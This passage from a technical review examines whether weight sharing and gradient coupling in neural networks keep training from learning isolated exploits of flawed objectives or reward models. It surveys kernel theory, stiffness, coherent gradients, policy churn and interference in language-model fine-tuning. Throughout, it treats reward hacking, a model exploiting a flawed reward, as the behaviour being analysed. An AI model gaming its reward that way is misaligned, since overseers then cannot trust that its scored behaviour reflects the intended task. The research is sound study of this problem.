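This equals $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for a single neighbour and approaches $1/(1-\rho)$ as $m$ grows. At $\rho = 0.93$, going from one neighbour to a thousand raises the value only from 7.4 to 14.3. The neighbours' gradients share a large component, so a weight change that avoids it for a few neighbours avoids it for nearly all of them.

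This weakens the second step of the coupling argument, that an isolated exploit requires a large weight change. When the weights could move in only one direction, a thousand neighbours with a relative change of 0.33 held an exploit to about 1% of its target. If the weights can move freely and the neighbours also have a kernel of 0.33 with one another, the exploit can reach its full target while the neighbours' outputs stay fixed. The squared length of the weight change this requires is only 1.5 times what it would be if the neighbours' outputs were free to change.

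A few neighbours that differ from one another can make $x$ harder to isolate than a thousand similar ones. If nine neighbours each have a kernel of 0.33 with $x$ and zero with one another, each neighbour's gradient covers a separate part of the gradient at $x$. Together they leave 2% of its squared length uncovered, so the isolation cost is 50. If they covered all of it, no weight change could isolate $x$, at least in the linear model.

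Even when an isolated change requires only a small change to the weights, gradient descent can take many steps to make it. With a thousand mutually similar neighbours at $\rho = 0.33$, the pattern that moves all the outputs together has an eigenvalue of 331, and every other pattern has 0.67. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, because longer steps overshoot. With steps of 1/331 on the summed loss, gradient descent fits the common pattern in one step but needs about 1,500 steps to get the isolated change to 95%. At $\rho = 0.93$, where the steps must be shorter, it needs about 40,000.

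### Sharp changes come last

The same rule holds for any number of training examples. Jacot and colleagues split the initial error into components along the kernel's eigenvectors. Each component decays as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits and a network 10,000 neurons wide, they found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first eigenvector, which moves all outputs almost equally, halves in about 15 units of time. Along the next two, it halves in about 640 and 890 units. Only about 1/512 of the squared size of an isolated change to one digit's output lies along the first eigenvector, and the rest lies along eigenvectors whose error decays more slowly.

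Standard networks tend to be slowest to learn patterns in which the output varies rapidly between nearby inputs. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with between 5 and 50 cycles. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. This preference is called spectral bias. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) explains the order of learning through the kernel's eigenvalues. A change confined to a small neighbourhood of inputs is a narrow spike, which requires high frequencies.

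Rahaman and colleagues also added oscillating noise to the training targets for MNIST digits. Slow oscillations lowered the network's best performance on held-out images. Fast ones hardly affected it, because the network learned the digits before the noise. With more training, the network fitted the fast noise too, and its held-out performance got worse. Spectral bias would likewise protect against an isolated exploit only until the network had trained long enough to fit it.

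Rahaman and colleagues also randomly perturbed the weights of a trained network and found that its high-frequency components degraded most. Later updates on other data might therefore tend to erase an isolated change, although gradient steps are not random perturbations.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. On CIFAR-10, training changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. The more accurate classifiers therefore tended to be smoother in the regions where an isolated exploit would need a spike.

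### Fitting any labels, and the damage nearby

Training can still produce an isolated change. Chen, He and Su (2020) point out in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* that a fixed kernel can fit any training labels exactly as long as its matrix on the training inputs is invertible. A network with more weights than examples usually meets this condition, but *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* shows that two-layer networks without biases cannot learn certain simple functions. If the matrix is invertible and training continues until the loss is zero, the linear model will reproduce even a single wrong label among a thousand correctly labelled neighbours. The difficulty of isolating the change then affects only how long training takes and how far the weights move.

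However, the calculation protects only the neighbours in the training set. The kernel determines the outputs at other inputs, and a wide kernel spreads the absurd label's effect to nearby inputs.

In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied a form of this problem in which every training label contains random noise. They proved that, when the number of input dimensions is fixed, models using common kernels, including those of wide ReLU networks, cannot fit the noise and still predict well at new inputs. A model could do both if each noisy label produced only a narrow spike. With these kernels, once the training error falls below the noise level, the error on new inputs stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however many examples there are. With $n$ examples, each noisy label spoils the predictions in a region of volume about $1/n$, so the $n$ regions together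 make up a constant share of the space.

Haas and colleagues then added a second, very narrow kernel to the usual smooth one and proved that the resulting model can fit every noisy label while its predictions at new inputs approach the best possible. The narrow kernel helps by lowering the isolation cost. For two inputs with $\rho = 0.99$, the isolation cost is 50 with the smooth kernel alone. A narrow kernel of height 0.1 lowers it to 4.8, because it adds 0.1 to each input's kernel with itself and nothing to the kernel between them.

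In a network, the equivalent is a ripple in the activation function. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave to the ReLU, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and roughly 16 cycles per unit of the neuron's input. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The plain ReLU network bent its whole curve towards the noise and predicted poorly between the points. The rippled network fitted the same points with sharp spikes, and its predictions elsewhere were close to optimal.

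So whether a network produces spikes or broad bumps depends on its architecture as well as on the sharing of weights. But the negative result may not apply to large models, because it concerns regression in a fixed number of dimensions. Haas and colleagues describe earlier work which found that fitted noise can be harmless when the dimension grows with the number of examples. Fitted noise is also harmless more often in classification than in regression. Images and text have many dimensions, so an ordinary network might isolate changes to its outputs on them without a special activation function.

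### Where the fixed kernel fails

Ordinary networks trained from scratch often leave the kernel regime. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a 21-layer convolutional network reached 75.57% accuracy, while the fixed kernel of its infinitely wide version reached 64.09%. They attribute part of the gap to the infinite-width kernel not depending on the labels. A photograph of a dog with a chair and one of a dog with a bench should have strong positive coupling when the task is to tell dogs from cats, but negative coupling when the task is to tell benches from chairs. The infinite-width kernel is the same for both tasks. In the networks that Chen and colleagues trained, coupling within a class grew relative to coupling between classes.

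Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that when networks learned to predict continuous values, the relative change at other inputs started small, rose quickly and then stayed large. Estimates from the start of such a run would therefore understate how strongly inputs are coupled later, and so how hard it is to isolate a change.

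Drift could also make isolation easier. If training created an internal feature that was active on the exploit's input and inactive on its neighbours, their gradients would become less similar and $\rho$ would fall. Fixed-kernel theory can't describe this process, so even if an isolated exploit is hard to learn at the initial weights, that does not prove it will remain hard.

Adam changes the coupling between inputs, so it also changes the isolation cost. Suppose a network has two weights, with gradients $(1,\,0.1)$ at $x$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$ at $x'$. Under plain gradient descent, $\rho$ is 0.98 and isolating $x$ costs 25 times as much as an unconstrained change. Adam divides each weight's gradient by roughly its typical size, which makes the second weight ten times as responsive relative to the first. This lowers $\rho$ to 0.82 and the relative cost to 3. Here the rescaling amplifies the small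 difference between the gradients that isolation depends on, but in other cases it could increase the coupling.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually moves them only a short distance, so the linear approximation is more likely to be accurate. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory to this case and proves that the kernel of a transformer (the usual language-model architecture) stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports the error of the linear approximation on two tasks for four language models with 7 to 34 billion weights. The error ranged from about 0.0007 to 0.018 and was smaller for the two larger models.

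In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) explicitly discouraged large moves from the starting weights $w_0$ by adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ now stands for the penalty's strength. They bounded the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linear version for squared error and gradient descent. Their experiments used a different loss and the AdamW optimiser on RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the output gap from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed near 80%. On a sentiment task, the gap rose from 2.79 without a penalty to 3.40 at $\lambda = 0.1$, then fell to 2.30 at $\lambda = 10$.

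Such a penalty turns the isolation cost from a delay into a limit. Suppose a flawed label calls for a change of $c$ at one input under squared error, the neighbours' outputs must stay fixed, and the isolation cost is $C$. Moving the output by $\delta$ leaves a loss of $\tfrac12(c-\delta)^2$ and incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}C\delta^2$. The best compromise is

$$\delta = \frac{c}{1+\lambda C}$$

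At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exploit goes 90% of the way if the isolation cost is 1.1, but 17% if it is 50. This version of the coupling argument holds however long training lasts, but it depends on a restraint on the weights as well as the coupling.

In language models, $\rho$ can be high even for statements that contradict each other. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, compared the gradients of facts and their negations in two Qwen3 models and one Olmo 3 model. The cosine was about 0.85, so a step that raises the score of a fact tends to raise the score of its negation too. If the gradients have equal lengths, raising the fact's score by 1 while holding the negation's fixed has an isolation cost of 3.6. The corresponding figure is 1.1 for raising both scores by 1, and 13 for raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1. These gradients covered only the last transformer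 block and the output layer, so the cosine over all the weights could be different.

The kernel also seems fairly stable in fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel's overall size changes but its direction barely does, with a cosine above 0.99 between the kernel matrices before and during fine-tuning. This similarity is good evidence about the large eigenvalues, but the isolation cost depends on the small ones. For two inputs, the kernel matrices with $\rho = 0.93$ and $\rho = 0.99$ have a cosine of 0.9995, yet their isolation costs are 7.4 and 50. A linear model can therefore predict ordinary behaviour accurately and still be wrong about isolated changes.

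Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often stays close to linear as well. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights, internal activations and outputs all change nearly in proportion to the number of training steps. This is surprising because when a layer's weights and inputs both change steadily, their product contains a term that grows with the square of the number of steps, but that term stayed small when measured.

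*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found that linear approximations often matched reasoning models trained this way, and that the models' internal representations changed little. The match may not last when training concentrates on problems the base model can hardly solve. Such training improved results on the hard problems, but prolonged training made the models worse at easy ones, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to large departures from the base model's representations. An exploit that takes prolonged optimisation to find could move training out of the kernel regime in the same way.

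*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares the linear model directly with the full network and shows that it can miss part of how the network forgets. The experiment fine-tuned models on text from artificial grammars with four levels of rules, using only half of the rules at each level, and tracked how often the models still generated text with the excluded rules. In the full network, one scaling law described how long this behaviour took to fade at every level. The linear version, also trained with Adam, followed the law only partly, and only in the larger grammars.

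## Measurements in image classifiers and reinforcement learning

How hard it is to change a network's output on one input without changing its outputs on others depends on how strongly the network couples similar inputs, which can only be determined by measurement. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups measured this coupling in image classifiers and game-playing agents, mostly using networks that are tiny by 2026 standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds results from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

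### One step on one input

He and Su call a network locally elastic if a step on one input changes the outputs a lot at similar inputs and gradually less at less similar ones. They measured the size of the relative change at $x'$ after a step on $x$.

He and Su's main experiment used two synthetic datasets. The two classes were loops that wind around each other in three dimensions in one dataset, and the walls of two nested boxes in the other. They trained ReLU networks and linear networks of the same size to tell the classes apart, and plotted the relative change between points of one class against their distance along the loop or wall. For the ReLU networks, the correlation was −0.97 on the loops and −0.92 on the boxes. For the linear networks, it was −0.48 and −0.14. For a network with sigmoid activations, which are smooth, it was −0.99 on the loops, so the effect does not depend on the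 ReLU's kink.

A correlation near −1 means that coupling falls consistently with distance, but it can still be strong. On the loops, the average relative change was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. If the weights can move in only one direction, six neighbours with a relative change of 0.44 are enough to make a full-sized exploit a net loss.

He and Su also tested ResNet-152, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. They updated it on a photograph of a tabby cat and compared its predictions for 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes before and after. Across 50 tabby cat photographs, the predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than those for warplanes (p = 0.0007). In one example, the change for a tiger cat was 15 times the change for a warplane, even though the warplane photograph was closer to the tabby cat photograph in pixel values. In this network, how much an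 update on one photograph changes the prediction for another seems to depend on what the two photographs depict.

The result is less clear than the p-value suggests, because the average relative change was 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, which is the opposite order. Both averages are also above 1, so on average the other images' predictions changed more than the trained image's own. The ratio becomes very large when the trained image's prediction barely changes, and a few such cases might account for these averages.

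Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, repeated the measurement on VGG-19, another pretrained ImageNet classifier, with 120 images per class, and again found larger effects between similar classes. Su suggests that similar images activate overlapping chains of features. A training step on a leopard image would then strengthen more of the features the network uses for tigers than of those it uses for brown bears. This explanation comes from a simplified graph model built to imitate training, and nobody has traced the chains in VGG-19.

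### Finding groups that the labels do not mention

Coupling might follow similarity only because training teaches a network which inputs share a label. He and Su tested for this by giving 500 images of one digit and 500 of another the same label, and training a network to distinguish them from a second set of digits. After each step on one of the 1,000 images, they recorded the changes in output on all of them. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to try to recover the two digits from these records.

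On MNIST, this worked for some pairs of digits. Clustering the raw pixels separated 5s from 9s with 56.3% accuracy, where 50% is chance. Clustering by relative change reached 89.3%, and a convolutional network with a kernel-based version of the measure reached 97.6%. The training labels did not distinguish 5s from 9s, so the network's coupling reflected a similarity learned from the images.

The method's accuracy depended heavily on the setup, though. For 5s and 8s, accuracy was 75.9% when the second set contained 3s and 9s, and 51.2% when it contained 2s and 6s. Starting from random weights instead of trained ones reduced the 75.9% to 50.9%. On CIFAR-10, the best of four variants scored between 53.5% and 63.0% on six pairs of classes, 0.5 to 6.7 points above the best linear variant. A small ResNet also did poorly on several MNIST pairs. The experiment is good evidence of hidden structure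 in coupling on simple images, but weak evidence of it on photographs.

Part of the weakness may come from the measure. Dan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes and, separately, on three classes of house-number digits. The original relative change, extended to several outputs, did not clearly separate pairs of images in the same class from pairs in different classes. They then replaced the difference in outputs with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Coupling was then consistently higher within classes than between them. During training, it stayed roughly constant within classes and fell between them.

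The one-step experiments are strong evidence that coupling exists, because the experimenter chooses the training example and nothing else changes between the two measurements. But they include no flawed objective, so they cannot show that coupling prevents exploits. An implication that He and Su draw gives some reason to doubt that it does. If updates are local, a network can fit the label of one input without much effect on most of the examples it has already learned. He and Su offer this as a possible explanation of how networks memorise random labels, and acknowledge that their discussion is not rigorous.

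### Stiffness

Relative change ignores whether the other input benefits. The stiffness measures of Fort and colleagues capture this by averaging, over many pairs of examples, either the sign of the inner product of their loss gradients or the cosine between them:

$$S_{\text{sign}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(g_1\cdot g_2)\right], \qquad S_{\cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}\right]$$

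A sign stiffness of 0.6 means that, ignoring exact zeros, in 80% of pairs a small step on one example lowers the loss on the other, and in 20% it raises it.

Fort and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on four sets of small images, froze the weights at various stages of training and computed gradients for fixed samples of about 500 to 3,000 images. At initialisation, a gradient step on one image helped others of its class but had no consistent effect on other classes. During training, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose, provided the network was powerful enough to learn the data. Once the network began to overfit, both kinds of stiffness fell towards zero. The same happened whether the pairs of images came from the training set, from held-out images or from one of each.

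Stiffness also reflected groupings absent from the training labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, arranged in groups of five related classes. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet to about 60% accuracy using only the 100 class labels. Stiffness was highest within a class, lower between classes of the same group, and lower still between unrelated classes. It was also somewhat higher among living things and among non-living things than between the two.

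When the language model BERT was fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate, stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero. Early in fine-tuning, training on one class therefore tended to worsen the model's performance on the others.

For images of the same class, stiffness also fell with distance. Fort and colleagues scaled all images to length 1, defined distance as 1 minus the cosine between two images, and fitted a line to stiffness against distance. The distance at which the line reaches zero is the dynamical critical length. It shrank during training, so later steps on an image helped a smaller neighbourhood around it.

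These results fit poorly with the coupling argument. Training on any image of a class raises the probability of the same label, so differences between the errors on two such images are unlikely to explain the fall in stiffness within classes. The kernel between them probably weakened or lost its consistent sign. In the linear model, isolating a change from inputs with a kernel of zero requires nothing extra, so an overfitted classifier might need little extra to hold isolated changes. However, the averages cover many kinds of pairs within a class, and an exploit's nearest neighbours could still be strongly coupled to it. Dan and colleagues also found no such fall within classes, though their measure ignores direction and they may have stopped training at a different stage.

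Fort and colleagues also compared five learning rates. Higher rates produced a smaller critical length, even among networks with the same training loss. The learning rate can apparently change how far updates spread without changing how well the network fits its training data. If coupling suppresses isolated exploits, higher learning rates should produce more of them. Fort and colleagues did not look for exploits, but comparing networks trained at different learning rates could test this claim.

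### Coherent gradients

Stiffness describes pairs of examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, asked what happens when many gradients add up. Suppose the gradient of example $a$ has two perpendicular parts, $g_{a1}$, which helps only $a$, and $g_{ab}$, which also helps $b$. If the gradient of $b$ has the same structure, the total is

$$g = g_{a1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b1}$$

When the gradients from two examples are added, the part they share counts twice, so the weights move further in the direction that helps both examples. The coherent-gradients hypothesis is that this bias explains why networks learn general patterns when they could memorise each example separately.

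The effect grows with the number of examples. To first order, a step on the summed loss lowers it in proportion to

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \sum_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{e\neq e'} g_e\cdot g_{e'}$$

The squared length of the sum of $m$ gradients, each of length 1, is $m$ if they are all perpendicular and $m^2$ if they are all identical. With 100 examples, the loss falls 100 times as fast when the gradients are identical as when they are perpendicular.

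Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on the 60,000 training images of MNIST by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. Wrong labels give similar images different target outputs, so their gradients should agree less. The network had one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons and trained for about 170 passes through the data. As predicted, it learned correct labels faster than wrong ones, and it learned more slowly when more labels were shuffled. Direct measurements on a sample of the gradients were also consistent with the hypothesis, but Chatterjee described their statistical significance as not overwhelming.

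The shuffled-label experiment is the closest of these to a test of an isolated exploit, because a wrong label rewards an unusual output on one image while similar images keep their usual labels. With 25% of labels shuffled, about 13,500 were wrong, since some images got their own label back by chance. The network eventually fitted all the wrong labels, so coupling delayed these isolated changes but didn't prevent them.

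In a second test, Chatterjee modified gradient descent to suppress weight changes driven by only a few images. For each weight, the procedure clipped the most extreme gradient values in each batch of 100 images, which had one value per image. When it clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy no longer rose above the share of correct labels, so the network apparently memorised few or none of the wrong ones. The network sometimes failed to learn all the correct labels too, and under heavy clipping its accuracy peaked and then declined.

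Clipped and ordinary training both update weights shared across inputs, but only clipped training, which limits rare gradients, avoided most of the isolated changes. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to prevent them in this network. A reward model has no wrong labels in this literal sense, and an exploit that raises its score on many inputs would produce coherent gradients, which clipping would leave mostly intact.

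Later measurements broadly agree with the hypothesis. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that gradients are more coherent for correctly labelled examples than for corrupted ones, and that the corrupted examples' gradients are too weak to interfere much with the correct examples' gradients, even when training runs to convergence. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), researchers extended the tests to ImageNet and 18-layer ResNets, but Chatterjee and a co-author later described the link between gradient alignment and generalisation as "complicated".

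### Forgetting and conflicting tasks

Harmful coupling was observed as early as 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained small networks on one set of addition facts and then on another. The networks lost the first set while learning the second, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The objective in the second stage includes no examples from the first, so forgetting them does not affect it. An exploit's side effects likewise do not affect the objective when they occur on inputs that the training data no longer covers.

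Forgetting persists in large models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a second domain typically lowers performance in the first. Earlier training can also obstruct later training. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. In the reverse order, the mathematics score was only 1.3 points lower. The paper links the difference to the spread of the models' output probabilities, which usually narrows during mathematics training and widens during chat training.

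Tasks can also interfere when a network trains on them all at once. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two task gradients conflicting if the cosine between them is negative. They point out that conflict alone is not a problem, because following the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply upwards. The update then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than the gradients predict.

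Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting component from each gradient. When $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and treats $g_2$ in the same way. Suppose the gradients have lengths 10 and 1 and a cosine of −0.5. To first order, an ordinary step of size $\eta$ on both tasks lowers the first loss by $95\eta$ and raises the second by $4\eta$. With PCGrad, the first falls by $75\eta$ and the second by $0.75\eta$.

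Yu and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single network trained normally learned fewer than half of the tasks in each of two sets, one of 10 and one of 50. With PCGrad, it learned all 10 and about 70% of the 50. Separate networks eventually matched these results but needed about 2 million more samples for the set of 10 and 15 million more for the set of 50. The shared network could therefore learn the tasks, and interference between gradients was probably a large part of what had held it back. Variants of PCGrad that corrected only the direction or only the length of the gradients did worse.

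A very large gradient on one input can outweigh small opposing gradients on others. In the example, ordinary training harms performance on the second task because the gain on the first is so much larger. The same can happen with exploits, so coupling protects least against an exploit when the reward for it is extreme.

### Policy churn

In reinforcement learning, a weight update can change an agent's choices in states that were not used in the update. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each possible action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. They compared the network before and after a single update and counted the states in which the greedy action changed.

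On Atari games, each update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, an agent that used only 32 recorded moves per update. For R2D2, a larger agent with a different architecture, the figure was about 6%. At a rate near 10%, an agent making 10 million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Even in Pong, with the agent already playing at its best, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

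To find the cause, they removed possible causes one at a time. Churn barely fell when they held the data fixed, or when they replaced the agent's own value estimates with observed returns as the training target. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network, which made the values a linear function of fixed features. In a toy game called Catch, they compared a lookup table with networks of increasing complexity, and churn correlated by far most strongly with whether a network was used. They conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network in which any update can affect every state.

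Little can be inferred from the 9% figure about how far the values themselves moved, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. A training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn substantially. In an image classifier trained on MNIST, the average image switched labels only about ten times during training.

Churn also complicates the idea that coupling protects against exploits, because coupling could help an agent discover them. Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the agent has tried it, and churn changes what the agent tries. Agents usually explore by taking some random actions, but DoubleDQN still learned well in many games when Schaul and colleagues switched off random actions after an initial phase, because churn kept changing its behaviour. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour,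 performance often collapsed.

### Interference between reasoning problems

Since 2025, researchers have found similar effects in language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-weight model on one problem at a time. Retraining the model on one earlier problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16. On a family of problems related to two others that it had already mastered, success fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23 of 64. The damage was concentrated, so the average over the full test set fell only from 80.16 to 78.47.

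Training on an easy problem can help or hinder learning on hard ones, depending on how similar the problems are. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on hard problems with one easy problem mixed in. When the base model represented the easy problem similarly to the hard ones, learning was slightly faster. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model improved on it but stalled on the hard ones. Direct coupling may not fully explain this, since easy problems also yield more correct answers to reward and so can dominate the updates.

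Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, followed such interference over whole training runs. They trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They tracked Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is. For the smallest model, average Pass@1 over four benchmarks rose steadily, while Pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. On the Minerva benchmark, the results were as follows:

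| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% | 24.0% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% | 29.4% | 66.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3% | 15.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

All three models became more reliable on average, but the two Qwen models could solve fewer problems. The Llama model's Pass@1 nearly doubled, while its Pass@256 rose only slightly.

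To connect this with coupling, Nguyen and colleagues took correct solutions that the base model had written for many problems and measured how each update changed the solutions' log-probabilities. The changes became more negative during training, and their overall size grew. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in log-probability were correlated with larger losses in Pass@128. This correlation could also arise without interference between problems, because a model that settles on one correct solution to a problem will assign less probability to its other solutions to that problem.

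*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) helps to explain why updates from different problems push in the same direction. It splits the tangent kernel into a part that depends on how similar the model's internal vectors are and a part that depends on how training changes those vectors. The average cosine between the internal vectors of different samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. If the inner product of every pair of these vectors is positive, the effect of the first part is that rewarding a token in one context pushes up that token more than any other in every context. Tomihari argues that this tends to make the model more confident in outputs to which it already gives high probability. The second part can distinguish contexts better and may counteract this effect.

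Coupling can also cause changes that the usual safeguards don't prevent. Many reinforcement learning methods use another kind of clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can shift the probability of a sampled answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that violations of this limit stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on solutions outside it. They also argue that the usual KL penalty offers little protection, because it hardly penalises a model for losing correct solutions to which it now assigns low probability. Their alternative method trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and reverses the KL penalty so that it heavily penalises forgetting the base model's answers. This method reduced the measured interference and raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's Pass@256 on Minerva to 71.7%, above the base model's 66.9%.

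## Measurements in language models

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a researcher can track the probability of every label after a weight update. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so researchers must choose which ones to track. Experiments that did this found that some updates changed responses to unrelated prompts, while others failed to change responses to prompts whose answers follow directly from the training text.

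### What rises with a trained response

Ren and Sutherland tested their three-factor formula on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets that pair every prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce the preferred responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of various responses to 500 of the training prompts. These responses included paraphrases, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

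The preferred responses became steadily more likely. Their paraphrases, the rejected responses and even the unrelated sentences rose slightly in probability at first and then fell, while scrambled words fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. A step on one response also pushes up the probability of others that have a large kernel with it. Ordinary English sentences apparently have enough in common for this to happen, but scrambled words get almost no increase. The opposing effect arises because probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the trained response gains must come from other responses. The first effect weakens as the model's error on the trained response shrinks, and the second then dominates.

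The declines don't depend on shared weights, because a lookup table with separate scores for every prompt would also show them if it used a softmax. Only the initial rise is evidence of coupling through the weights. A control experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this interpretation of the rise. When they trained the model on the preferred responses, paraphrases of those responses fell more slowly than the answer the model had originally given. When they trained it on the rejected responses instead, paraphrases of the rejected responses had this advantage.

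Throughout training, the model also became more likely to answer a question with the training answer to a different question. For example, a question about cooking might become more likely to get an answer about tax, even though no training example would pair the two. Good paraphrases of the correct answer eventually became less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the rise in mismatched answers is why some fine-tuned models answer a question with facts or phrases that belong to a different one. The model had been trained on the exact words of the mismatched answer, and this apparently mattered more than whether they suited the question.

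They also compared paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the wording with ones that kept the format but changed the meaning. The format-keeping paraphrases usually had higher probabilities, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning may depend more on format than on meaning. This is weak evidence, because such a gap could exist before training. Another comparison suggests the opposite, because the probability curves for training and held-out prompts differed more for the meaning-keeping paraphrases than for the format-keeping ones.

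### The squeezing effect

Preference training also teaches a model what not to answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For a given pair of responses, the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 40, the gap grows by 30 and the loss decreases.

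Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of the preferred response typically rose for a while and then fell, though more slowly than that of the rejected one. Nearly every other response they tracked also became less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, some other output must have become more likely.

A model with four possible next tokens shows what gains. Let their probabilities be 80%, 10%, 8% and 2%, and suppose that training pushes against token D, the least likely one. Ordinary training on D would move the logits in proportion to $e_D - \pi$, where $e_D$ has a 1 for D and zeros elsewhere. Pushing against D reverses the sign:

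$$\Delta z = s\,(\pi - e_D)$$

With a strength of $s = 1$, the logit of D changes by $0.02 - 1 = -0.98$. Every other logit rises by that token's own probability, so A gains 0.80, B gains 0.10 and C gains 0.08. The softmax then turns these logits back into probabilities:

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.7% | 75.1% |
| B | 10% | 5.6% | 12.7% |
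| C | 8% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

D had little probability to lose and falls by only 1.6 points, but A gains 9.7. The other 8.1 points come from B and C, which training did not target. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that in a classifier with fixed internal features, penalising one label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. The effect is stronger when the model is already confident and the penalised label is already unlikely. Penalising A, the most likely token, has a milder effect and raises all the other tokens. This may partly explain why preference training works better on responses sampled from the model itself, which usually already have a high probability.

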